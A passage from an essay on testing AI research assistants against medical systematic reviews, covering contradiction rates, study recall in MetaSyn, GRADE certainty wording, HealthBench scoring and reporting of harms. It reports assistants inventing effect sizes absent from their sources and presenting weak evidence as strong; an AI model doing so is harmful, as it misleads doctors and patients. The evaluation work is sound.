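The share of answers with at least one contradiction also needs careful interpretation, because an answer that makes more claims has more chances to contradict the review. Across all systems and settings, this share ranged from 45% to 84%. With blocking on, it was 80.6% for GPT-5.1, which wrote about 53 claims per answer, and 44.8% for DR Tulu, a small open research agent that wrote about 16. The share of individual claims that were contradicted was slightly higher for DR Tulu, at 5.3% compared with 4.5% for GPT-5.1.

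Long answers also give the model judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly labelled one claim in 100 as a contradiction, about 41% of flawless 53-claim answers would appear to contain at least one. Before publishing a contradiction rate, a tester should have a doctor confirm a sample of the flagged claims.

### What went wrong in the answers

Jung and colleagues read 30 of the answers to find out why they contradicted the reviews or left things out, and give three examples. In one, o3-deep-research answered a question about surgery for bleeding in the brain. It wrote that large trials, including STICH and STICH II, had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery with early open surgery. The Cochrane reviewers, however, concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths.

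Jung and colleagues count this as getting the direction of the effect wrong. However, the assistant's sentence is about early open surgery and the reviewers' conclusion is about clot removal in general, so both could be true. The answer would still mislead a doctor who took it as a verdict on surgery as a whole. The assistant probably answered a narrower question than it was asked, which a label such as "wrong direction" does not show.

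Gemini 3 Pro called the DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, "a powerful intervention" for preventing cardiovascular disease and wrote that "high-quality evidence" supported it. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low and found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive. Gemini's claim covered both risk factors and disease. A diet can lower blood pressure without having been shown to prevent strokes, so an answer needs to treat the two separately.

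Sonar Reasoning Pro wrote that programmes to change the diet and exercise of children under ten with obesity led to "clinically meaningful" reductions in body mass index and consistent improvements in activity, eating habits and knowledge. Jung and colleagues quote a much weaker claim from the review, that the programmes "may slightly improve" the children's quality of life.

Only the Sonar answer came from a clean-room run. The other two assistants could have opened the review, but they still gave a different account of the evidence.

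The assistants' search logs support the same conclusion. Of 20 logs chosen at random, 18 contained errors in combining the evidence, and six contained errors in finding or choosing sources. Some assistants claimed that the treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain", even after retrieving the Cochrane review. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. A tester can catch many invented numbers automatically by searching the retrieved text for every figure in the answer. A person should then check the missing figures, because some will be legitimate conversions, such as "64% fewer cases" from a risk ratio of 0.36.

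Search errors are probably more common than six in 20, because a log records only the studies that an assistant found. To count the studies the assistant missed, the tester needs the list of studies that the reviewers included.

### Following the studies from search to report

*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides those lists for 422 meta-analyses from the Nature Portfolio journals and uses 86 of them for testing. The systems search a closed collection of 140,585 articles from PubMed instead of the web, and software removes the original meta-analysis from the results. Each system then writes a report that names the studies it included. If a study is missing, the tester can see whether the search failed to find it or the model left it out later.

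The most revealing runs use one model, GPT-5.4, in several set-ups. In the "one pass" runs, it received the titles and abstracts of up to 200 articles and wrote the report all at once. GPT-Researcher is an open-source agent that searches repeatedly. Xie and colleagues' ProtoMA decides on each article separately before writing anything.

| Set-up | Right studies found | Right studies named in the report |
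|---|---|---|
| One pass, ordinary search | 91.7% | 48.4% |
| One pass, right studies placed first | 100% | 48.6% |
| One pass, only the right studies supplied | 100% | 48.0% |
| GPT-Researcher, ordinary search | 72.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-Researcher, right studies placed first | 93.6% | 48.8% |
| ProtoMA, ordinary search | 79.3% | 39.3% |

Even when GPT-5.4 received only the right studies, it named fewer than half of them, and in eight of the 86 reports it named none. This may be partly because it tends to stop after about a dozen. The one-pass reports listed 10 to 13 articles on average, while the meta-analyses had about 20 each in the collection. But length cannot fully explain the omissions, because when the right studies were at the top of the search results, copying the first 12 results would have captured 74.4% of them.

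These figures may understate how many studies the models used, because a study can influence a conclusion without being listed. Some articles also cannot be judged from an abstract. Still, when an assistant names only half the studies, readers cannot check the rest.

The results for GPT-Researcher complicate the findings from the SciConBench logs. Better search results raised the share of right studies in its reports by more than 18 percentage points, so poor searching had made those reports substantially worse. For one-pass GPT-5.4, better search results made no difference. A developer who knew only the final score could not tell which part of the system to fix.

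Finding more studies did not clearly produce better conclusions. Xie and colleagues labelled each meta-analysis's conclusion positive, negative or mixed, and the systems matched the label in 51% to 62% of cases. With 86 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the ranking of the systems means little. The "mixed" label is also too broad for a test of contested evidence, because it combines conflicting results, findings of no effect and conclusions that merely describe the research.

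On MetaSyn, the one-pass systems made the right decision about 95% of the articles they saw, but a system that rejected everything would be right about 92% of the time, because only about 17 of the 200 articles in an average set belonged in the meta-analysis. Between 71% and 79% of the studies the one-pass systems listed were scored as correct, which is probably an underestimate. Xie and colleagues matched studies to PubMed by title and linked only about two-thirds of them, so a system may be marked wrong for listing a study that the original meta-analysis included.

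MetaSyn does not test whether a system copies the right numbers out of each study. Testers can use OxRML's *AgentSLR* for this, a dataset released with a 2026 paper on epidemiological reviews. It includes people's decisions about which studies to keep, based on abstracts and on full texts, and the values they extracted from the studies they kept. Testers can also use the decisions to check whether an assistant discards studies at the abstract stage that people kept after reading them in full. The extracted values describe how diseases behave rather than how well treatments work, so good results might not carry over to questions about drugs.

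### Is blocking fair?

Clean-room testing can remove legitimate sources along with the leaks. For example, a trial report may mention Cochrane only because it cites an earlier review. The filter blocked at most 7.3% of page visits, and three of the 25 blocked pages in the check were harmless, which suggests that assistants needlessly lost fewer than one page in 100. The filter affected Google searches more, acting on between half and four-fifths of them for most systems.

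A blocked page can also contain both the answer and useful evidence. For example, a clinical guideline that quotes the review may also list all the important trials. So we cannot attribute the drop in scores under blocking entirely to leakage, although Jung and colleagues largely do. To separate the effect of leakage from that of lost evidence, researchers could take the unblocked runs and compare the answers of assistants that opened the review with those of assistants that did not. They could also repeat the test with the same number of harmless pages blocked at random.

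The experts also had evidence that the assistants could not get. Cochrane reviewers searched five databases and several trial registries for a 2025 review of talking therapy for insomnia in people with cancer, and found 21 trials with 2,431 participants. Some of those databases require a subscription, but the paper search in SciConBench covers only open-access articles. Reviewers may also ask a trial's authors for unpublished figures. It would be unfair to penalize an assistant for omitting a number that is not on the open web. The tester could have someone identify the reference claims that open sources support, and calculate recall on those alone. The 75% rule in MedEvidence follows the same principle.

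Jung and colleagues block search results published after the review, but reviewers stop searching well before they publish. The gap was 11 months in the cholera review, so an assistant could find a trial published in that time that the reviewers never saw. Using the date of the reviewers' last search as the cutoff would be fairer, and it can change scores considerably. When Xie and colleagues removed articles published after the year of the original search, the share of right studies among the top 20 results rose from 53.5% to 66.4%.

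The most practical objection to blocking the review is that a real user would want the assistant to find it, which is a good reason to run the test both with and without blocking. A doctor who asks about Shanchol is better served by an accurate account of the Cochrane review than by the assistant's own attempt to pool the trials, and the test without blocking shows whether she would get one. The clean-room version is a better guide to how the assistant handles questions that nobody has reviewed, or where the review is too old to rely on, because it has no reliable review to copy.

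For many real questions, a review exists but new trials have come out since. The *Shared Task on Systematic Review Updates*, a 2026 competition, uses 35 updated Cochrane reviews and lets entrants use the list of studies in each review's earlier version. A test of written conclusions could work the same way. The tester would give the assistant the old review, let it search for newer trials, and ask whether the conclusion still holds.

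Such a test should draw at least half its questions from reviews whose conclusions changed when they were updated. Jung and colleagues cite research by French and colleagues which found that most updates leave the conclusion unchanged, so an assistant could otherwise score well by repeating the old answer every time.

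## Testing whether uncertainty is preserved

Gemini 3 Pro's answer about the DASH diet presented low-certainty evidence as high-quality. In *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models for Medical Systematic Reviews*, by Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues (2023), 16 experts on systematic reviews had already raised concerns about confident but inaccurate text after looking at summaries written by early models. To measure how often models make this kind of error, a tester has to compare how sure each statement sounds with how sure experts are of it.

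### Three things called certainty

Testers often confuse the certainty of the evidence, the certainty a text expresses and the model's confidence in its own answer. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence, usually with GRADE. Expressed certainty is how sure the text sounds, regardless of how strong the evidence is. Testers estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly.

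Uncertainty in the evidence can differ widely from an assistant's uncertainty about what the evidence shows. An assistant that has just read a review can be almost certain that the reviewers rated the evidence very low, and should then state plainly that the evidence is very uncertain. An assistant that failed to open the trial reports may have little basis for its answer even though the evidence is strong. "I'm not sure whether this works" could describe either situation, so a tester can't score it without knowing which the assistant means.

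A model's confidence is also a poor guide to how much experts disagree. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of a patient's condition, pooled up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pooled answers matched the spread of doctors' opinions better than any one model's did, but still showed far more certainty than the doctors did. Getting the same answer from a model 15 times is therefore weak evidence that a question is settled.

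### The GRADE wording as a scoring key

In *GRADE guidelines 26*, Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019) set out standard wording for each level of certainty. They tried out drafts in workshops and in a survey of 110 people, most of them specialists in review or guideline methods. The first two columns below give their wording for a treatment that reduces a bad outcome, and the other two give a scoring key based on that wording.

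| Certainty of the evidence | Standard wording | Inflated | Over-hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | "reduces" | – | "probably reduces" or weaker |
| Moderate | "probably reduces" or "likely reduces" | "reduces" | "may reduce" or weaker |
| Low | "may reduce" or "the evidence suggests" it reduces | "probably reduces" or stronger | "the evidence is very uncertain" |
| Very low | "the evidence is very uncertain", or "may reduce" followed by that warning | "may reduce" without the warning, or stronger | – |

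The evidence that two doses of Shanchol reduce cholera cases over two years has moderate certainty, so the correct wording is "probably reduce". "Reduce" is one level too strong, and "may reduce" is one level too weak. An answer can instead give the estimate and state its certainty grade, which Santesso and colleagues also accept.

The key should treat words about size separately from words about certainty. "Reduces slightly" is a confident statement about a small effect, while "may result in a large reduction" is a tentative statement about a large one. Santesso and colleagues judge size from the best estimate, preferably in absolute numbers. The same risk ratio of 0.84 for hip fractures means about 3 fewer per 1,000 people if 20 would otherwise have one, but 32 fewer if 200 would. They account for the width of the confidence interval in the certainty rating, so a wide interval can change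 "reduces" to "may reduce", but never to "makes no difference".

Some of the wording in the table is less clear than it looks. Survey respondents complained that "may" could also mean "may not". In one example, 57% of them found "suggests" unacceptable for low-certainty evidence, although Santesso and colleagues kept it as an option. Respondents also said readers could misinterpret "we are uncertain", and preferred "the evidence is uncertain". This distinction matters even more for an assistant, because its readers may not know whether it is describing the studies or its own search. If reviewers report that a rating was borderline between two levels, the key should accept the wording for both.

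The key should rely on the reviewers' ratings, not their prose. In the Cochrane mask review, for example, the results section follows the standard wording for moderate certainty, but the conclusion does not. *Beyond statistical significance* examines 2,337 Cochrane reviews and identifies 139 cases in which the reviewers emphasised a difference that was not statistically significant. In 26.6% of these cases, they made an absolute claim without acknowledging the statistical uncertainty. An assistant that copied such a claim exactly would still overstate the certainty of the evidence.

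### Counting errors in both directions

Suppose an assistant's answers contain 100 claims that match findings in the reference answers. For 60 of them the evidence has high certainty, and for 40 it has low certainty. A judge sorts the claims by how sure they sound:

| Reference grade | "reduces" | "probably reduces" | "may reduce" | "very uncertain" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 54 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
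| Low | 22 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 40 |

The assistant states 22 of the 40 low-certainty claims flatly, so its inflation rate is 55%. It needlessly hedges 6 of the 60 well-supported claims, so its over-hedging rate is 10%.

An assistant that puts "may" in front of every claim would have a perfect inflation rate of 0%. It would also hedge all 60 well-supported claims, so its over-hedging rate would be 100%. A doctor reading its answers couldn't tell a proven vaccine from a doubtful one. A developer who measured only inflation could easily train a product to behave like this, so testers should publish the two rates together.

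The two rates can be combined into a single score, 1 − inflation rate − over-hedging rate, which is 0.35 for this assistant. A perfect assistant scores 1, and one that hedges everything or nothing scores 0. An assistant that hedged 30% of its claims regardless of the evidence would have an inflation rate of about 70% and an over-hedging rate of about 30%, so it would also score about 0. The share of claims with suitable wording is less useful because, like overall accuracy, it depends on the mix of claims in the test.

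The 55% figure counts only flat statements. Seven more of the low-certainty claims use "probably", which is also too strong under the GRADE key, so counting them raises the inflated share to 29 of 40, or 73%. Testers should decide in advance which count they will report, and publish the whole table so that readers can calculate the other. They shouldn't average the errors across claims, because an assistant that overstates half of its claims and understates the other half, each by one level, would have an average error of zero.

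With only 40 low-certainty claims, the margin of error on the 55% is about 15 percentage points. The interval for the over-hedging rate runs from about 4% to 21%. Both would be wider if many of the claims came from the same answers.

An assistant can also keep its inflation rate low by leaving out findings with weak evidence. (In the MedEvidence tests, models rarely chose the *uncertain effect* label.) The tester should therefore report how many of the reference's low-certainty findings appear in the answers. A general disclaimer, such as advice to consult a doctor, shouldn't count as a hedge, because it doesn't identify which findings are doubtful. Applying a finding to a broader group of patients than the trials studied is a separate error, even if the claim correctly says "may".

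### How rewriting changes expressed certainty

Most assistants don't stick to the GRADE wording. They call treatments "promising" or "effective", or write that a drug "is linked to" fewer deaths, and no key can list every such phrase. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking models to rewrite a sentence, then having a judge decide whether the original or the rewrite sounds more certain.

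The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was given the two versions as Text A and Text B, with nothing to show which was the original, and picked one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed. If the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions, Belem and colleagues counted the pair as a tie. Their main measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites that sound more or less certain than the original. They also tested older programs that score each text by itself, but these gave high scores to nearly everything and often missed the difference between moderately certain and very certain texts.

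People agree only weakly on such comparisons. Belem and colleagues had 129 people judge pairs from a set of 240, and agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as kappa, was only about 0.25. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The judge is therefore at least as good as one more human rater, but neither is reliable on a single pair. A tester can use this method to compare rates across hundreds of rewrites, but not to prove that a particular sentence is inflated.

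The main test used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased a sentence or rewrote it for a new audience. The rewrites for a new audience turned scientific findings into newspaper copy and radiology sentences into simple language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which the certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
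|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The most striking figure, 75%, comes from rewriting science as news, which conventionally uses confident language. Even so, the same judge found a change in only 23.9% of news versions written by people. The comparison is rough because the journalists may have had more information than one sentence.

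Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science but raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on radiology. Llama was balanced on science but lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology. If the judge's mistakes were random, they would overstate the total number of changes but pull the ratio of raised to lowered certainty towards 1. The tendency to raise certainty is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

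Part of such an imbalance could be an artefact, because a tentative sentence has more room to become more certain. Belem and colleagues therefore also split the results by how certain the original sentence was, which roughly separates the rate of inflation from the rate of over-hedging. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences and weakened 20% to 50% of the confident ones. On radiology, models typically strengthened 25% to 30% of the tentative sentences and weakened fewer than 16% of the confident ones.

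Repeated paraphrasing made more of the medical sentences sound too certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences over five rounds, each time working from its previous paraphrase, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after the first round to 40% after the fifth. Across the models, the increase was 13 to 20 percentage points. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed. In the science text, nearly all the distortion appeared in the first round. This matters for assistants that summarise each study, merge the summaries and then shorten the result, because each stage is another rewrite. A tester with access to the intermediate texts can apply the same pairwise comparison at each stage.

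Belem and colleagues' main results come from single sentences and mostly small models, but they also ran some tests on larger models and longer texts. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of the news rewrites, which was better than Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 27.4% of the radiology paraphrases, which was hardly better. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1% of the news rewrites, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano, and in 19.0% of the radiology paraphrases, which was better than nano.

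The test on 500 whole research abstracts is the closest to what a research assistant does. The five original models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims the judge could match between the two texts, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. On whole radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of the sentences changed. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they have not checked the whole-document scoring against human judgements as thoroughly as the sentence scoring.

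The researchers also tested whether models strengthen the claims they rate as true, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of about −0.1). This is further evidence that a model's confidence in a claim is distinct from the certainty it expresses.

The pairwise method measures only changes from the source's wording, without checking that wording against the evidence. If an abstract contained spin, a model that paraphrased it faithfully would get a perfect score. A test of an assistant therefore needs to compare its wording with the source, to see whether the assistant added certainty, and with the GRADE rating, to see whether the reader ends up with the right impression.

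### Asking a model to grade the evidence

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models can grade clinical evidence, as they would need to if a developer had an assistant print a grade next to each claim. He asked 22 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to rate the evidence behind short clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Six returned no usable grades, because they gave nearly every claim the same grade or ignored the required format. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Including eight graded examples in the prompt didn't help (21.8%).

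Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it processes a claim. The classifiers got a median of 47.0% of the grades right. He concludes that the models carry information about evidence strength that their stated grades do not convey.

The classifiers' score of 47.0% is slightly below the 48.5% they would get by always answering "low", the grade of 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims. A better measure is how well they rank claims. Given one claim with a particular grade and one without it, they ranked the one with that grade higher about 72% of the time, averaged over the four grades, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' stated grades had almost no correlation with the true ones, so the classifiers did identify the grades better than the models stated them.

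But the internal states add no useful information beyond the wording of the claim. Tayebi Arasteh built another classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim, with no language model, and it ranked claims correctly 79% of the time. Adding the internal states made the result slightly worse. Classifiers trained on claims from two grading systems did no better than chance on claims from a third. He therefore calls the signal largely lexical, meaning it reflects the vocabulary of the claims rather than an understanding of the studies behind them. Hedging words, length and word frequency don't fully explain the signal, though, because the internal states did better than a classifier based on those features.

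The chance-level result also shows that people shouldn't trust a grade that one of these models produces from a one-sentence claim, but it doesn't show how well a current assistant would grade evidence after reading the studies. The models didn't see the trial reports, and a human reviewer would struggle to grade a trial from a single sentence. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomised trials. Tayebi Arasteh graded these by ranking the trials on an automated risk-of-bias score and dividing them into bands, so the grades are not expert GRADE ratings.

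Testers can check directly whether an assistant preserves uncertainty by asking it to give a GRADE rating for each outcome in a fixed-source test, then scoring the rating separately from the prose. If the assistant labels the two-year Shanchol evidence "moderate" but writes that two doses "prevent cholera", the grade is right but the wording overstates the certainty. If it writes "probably reduce" but labels the evidence "high", the reader gets conflicting information about how certain the evidence is.

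### What HealthBench measures

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, includes a theme on responding under uncertainty. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that makes a rival medical assistant, describes the scoring. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available, and negative scores count as zero.

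In one example, a user demands to know the definite cause of a headache but refuses to give any more information. The answer gets five points for hedging appropriately and five for addressing the question and recommending professional advice. This is a sensible test of caution, but the uncertainty comes from the missing details, which no systematic review could supply. A research assistant could therefore do well on such questions and still describe weak trials as proof.

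Physicians labeled part of the HealthBench collection by type of uncertainty, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses those labels. "Reducible" uncertainty comes from missing details or ambiguous phrasing, while "irreducible" uncertainty means that the medical question itself is open. Other conversations have no uncertainty. To test how an assistant handles mixed evidence, a tester could look for answers that overstate certainty in the conversations with only irreducible uncertainty, and for over-hedging in those with none.

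Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians were no more likely to disagree about whether an answer met a criterion when the medicine was uncertain. They disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% with only irreducible uncertainty and 28.0% with reducible uncertainty. This suggests that physicians can agree on how an answer should handle medical uncertainty, as long as the question is clear and complete. However, the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nearly all the cases had just two graders.

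Recent HealthBench results do not show whether models have improved at preserving uncertainty, because OpenAI gives no separate score for the uncertainty theme. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scores 55.0 out of 100, compared with 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. It scores 31.4 on the 1,000 hardest conversations, up from 22.9, and 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, a related test of clinicians' requests, up from 38.4. It scores 95.5 on the subset scored by criteria that physicians had agreed on, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists explaining uncertainty among the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant, but gives no score for it.

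These scores also include an adjustment for length. On the main test, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, which raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. The adjustment stops models from earning points by writing more, but it can also lower the score of an answer that takes space to explain carefully why the evidence is weak. Anyone comparing scores should check both the adjustment and the date. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI revised its HealthBench figures for GPT-6 Astra because it had run the test with the wrong settings.

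### Prompts and formats that might help

Belem and colleagues provide the best evidence on prompts. They took prompts for rewriting scientific sentences and added instructions, one after another, to keep the meaning, to add nothing unsupported, and to keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of rewrites that changed in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites.

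Only the instruction about certainty brought inflation and deflation roughly into balance. The other two reduced both, but the rewrites still tended to inflate certainty. Even with the instruction about certainty, about 40% of the rewrites sounded either more certain or less certain than the original. The prompt is worth using and takes almost no effort to add, but a tester who looked only at the average change would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. Belem and colleagues tested these instructions only on scientific findings, so their effect on medical text is unknown.

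Developers often set models to always pick the most probable next word, instead of sampling among likely ones, to make answers more repeatable. This setting increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly because more rewrites became too certain. Testers should therefore use the same settings as the product.

Neither Belem and colleagues nor Tayebi Arasteh tested whether a particular answer layout keeps the wording in line with the evidence. GRADEpro, the software many reviewers use for their summary tables, offers one model. The reviewer enters the certainty and size of an effect, and the program generates the matching standard sentence, which the reviewer can edit. An assistant could likewise fill in these two fields for each outcome and leave the sentence to ordinary software, so that "moderate" certainty would always produce "probably". The assistant could still choose the wrong grade, so a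 tester would need to run the same questions with and without these fields and compare the error rates.

Belem and colleagues suggest having a second program compare each rewrite with its source and reject any rewrite that changes the certainty. A test of such a system should use a different program to score the answers. Otherwise, the assistant would get good marks for satisfying its own filter, including on the many pairs where people disagree with the filter.

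## Testing whether benefits and harms are reported separately

An assistant can word every claim with the right degree of certainty and still mention only a treatment's benefits. A single score for the whole answer can hide this omission, because a full account of the benefits makes up for the missing harms. Benefits and harms therefore need separate scores. They also need separate entries in the reference answer, because the evidence on harms is usually more limited and often comes from different studies.

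### Why the evidence on harms is weaker

Researchers usually make a trial just large enough to detect the benefit they hope for. For example, a trial with about 1,350 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in heart attacks from 10% to 7%. It would need about 23,500 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in a rare harm from 0.1% to 0.2%.

*CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) adds that many trials exclude people with other illnesses and are too short to reveal harms that develop slowly. In some trials, everyone takes the drug for a while before randomisation and the researchers drop those who react badly, so the randomised part of the trial undercounts the harms.

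Trial reports also omit harms that occurred. Junqueira and colleagues cite research showing that published reports left out more than half of the deaths and suicides in trials of psychiatric drugs. A checklist for reporting harms has existed since 2004, but across 522 trials, compliance with its items ranged from 9% to 69%. *Side-effects of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy* checked eight trials against the 2022 version, and the median trial met half of the applicable items.

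Systematic reviews often make the problem worse. *PRISMA harms checklist* (Zorzela, Loke and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of Cochrane reviews in which 76% of the included studies reported the main harm inadequately. In a similar analysis of benefits, 31% of trials did not report the main outcome. The gap is wide, although the two measures aren't identical.

Reviewers often look for rare or late harms in observational studies, reports to drug regulators and unpublished data. This evidence is often less certain, so a good answer may state a benefit firmly and a harm tentatively.

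### What a summary should report about harms

The two checklists are for people who write up trials and reviews, but a tester can adapt them for summaries. For each important harm, a summary should give:

- the event, how the researchers looked for it and for how long;
- the number of people affected in each group, even if it is zero;
- the relative and absolute difference, with confidence intervals;
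- a plain statement if nobody measured the harm.

(Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, have since updated the main checklist for trials, so testers should compare their requirements with it.)

The first item matters because researchers record more harms when they ask patients about specific symptoms than when they wait for complaints. The definition of the event can also change the result. Zorzela and colleagues reprint the abstract of a review of bisphosphonates (drugs for weak bones) and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). The odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio when events are rare, was 1.47 (interval 1.01 to 2.14) for serious cases and 1.14 (interval 0.96 to 1.36) for all cases. An assistant that reported only the result for all cases would leave out the more worrying result for serious cases.

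Relative effects alone can make a rare harm look common. Junqueira and colleagues give the example of a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, in which 86 of 4,717 treated patients had reactions at the injection site, compared with 29 of 4,715 on placebo. The risk was almost three times as high with the drug, but the absolute increase was about 12 people per 1,000.

Junqueira and colleagues advise against calling a treatment "safe", because the word suggests that it has no harms when the writer may only mean that its benefits seemed to outweigh them. The cholera reviewers' phrase "safe and well-tolerated" has this problem.

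### What "no events" rules out

If 300 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1%. This estimate comes from the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Nobody in either group of the albiglutide trial got thyroid cancer. By the rule of three, zero cases among the 4,717 treated patients is consistent with a rate as high as about 6 per 10,000 over the period of the trial. An assistant could correctly write that no cases occurred among the 4,717 treated patients, but not that the drug doesn't cause thyroid cancer.

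The rule works only if the researchers looked for the event at the right time. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause a dangerous fall in platelets 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. Junqueira and colleagues mention a trial that checked for this on days 1 to 5 after surgery. Readers can learn very little from a count of zero in such a trial, however many patients took part.

"No events reported" may also mean that nobody counted them. Zorzela and colleagues ask reviewers to state whether they treated unreported events as zero, and testers can ask an assistant to do the same. The reference answer should record either a zero with the number of people studied or "not measured", and an answer that confuses the two should lose marks.

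### Hormone therapy as a test case

Hormone therapy after the menopause is a good test case because large randomised trials measured both its benefits and its harms. The most important were the two main trials of the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), which began in the United States in the 1990s. One tested oestrogen with a progestin, a hormone that protects the lining of the womb. The other tested oestrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy.

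The table is a key for the combined treatment, with one row per outcome. The absolute numbers come from *Hormone Therapy for the Primary Prevention of Chronic Conditions in Postmenopausal Persons*, a 2022 review by Gartlehner, Patel and colleagues for the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent expert panel. The relative effects come from the panel's recommendation, *Hormone Therapy in Postmenopausal Persons* (2022). All are hazard ratios except the one for fractures, which is a risk ratio. Hazard ratios compare rates over time and can be read much like risk ratios.

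| Outcome | Type | Relative effect (95% interval) | Cases per 10,000, hormones and placebo | Difference per 10,000 (95% interval) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures | Benefit | 0.79 (0.66–0.94) | 864 and 1,094 | 230 fewer (66–372) | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | Benefit | 0.81 (0.70–0.94) | 403 and 482 | 78 fewer (15–133) | 5.6 |
| Colorectal cancer | Benefit | 0.62 (0.43–0.89) | 59 and 93 | 34 fewer (9–51) | 5.6 |
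| Urinary incontinence | Harm | 1.49 (1.36–1.63) | 1,707 and 1,145 | 562 more (412–726) | 1.0 |
| Gallbladder disease | Harm | 1.57 (1.36–1.80) | 723 and 463 | 260 more (169–364) | 5.6 |
| Blood clots in veins | Harm | 2.06 (1.57–2.70) | 246 and 126 | 120 more (68–185) | 5.6 |
| Probable dementia | Harm | 2.05 (1.21–3.48) | 179 and 91 | 88 more (15–212) | 4.0 |
| Stroke | Harm | 1.37 (1.07–1.76) | 187 and 135 | 52 more (12–104) | 5.6 |
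| Invasive breast cancer | Harm | 1.24 (1.01–1.53) | 242 and 191 | 51 more (6–106) | 5.6 |

A complete key also has a column for certainty. The tester should fill it with the strength-of-evidence ratings that Gartlehner and colleagues gave each major outcome. The USPSTF's "moderate certainty" would be the wrong rating to use, because it describes the panel's confidence that the treatment has no net benefit for preventing disease.

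The key needs a third type of row for outcomes with no clear difference. The pooled risk ratio was 1.12 (interval 0.94 to 1.33) for coronary heart disease and 1.01 (0.88 to 1.16) for deaths from any cause. Doctors once prescribed hormones to prevent heart attacks, so a reader would want the answer to include the heart disease result.

Oestrogen alone needs its own answer key. It also reduced fractures and diabetes and increased strokes, clots, gallbladder disease and incontinence, but the breast cancer result was the opposite. After about 20 years of follow-up, women who had taken oestrogen alone had a lower risk of breast cancer than the placebo group (hazard ratio 0.78). An assistant that gave a single breast cancer result for "hormone therapy" would be wrong about one of the two treatments.

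The table omits relief of hot flushes, the main reason women take hormones, because the USPSTF considered only the prevention of disease. If the test question is about a woman with hot flushes, the answer key needs a row for that benefit, taken from another review. Otherwise an assistant would get a lower precision score for mentioning the best-established benefit.

Age affects the absolute numbers more than the relative ones. The women in the WHI trials were 63 on average, and for most outcomes the relative effects did not differ by age. But younger women have fewer strokes to begin with. If 40 in 10,000 would have a stroke without treatment, a hazard ratio of 1.37 means about 15 more, not 52. The dementia result comes only from women aged 65 and over.

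### The dispute over the US warning label

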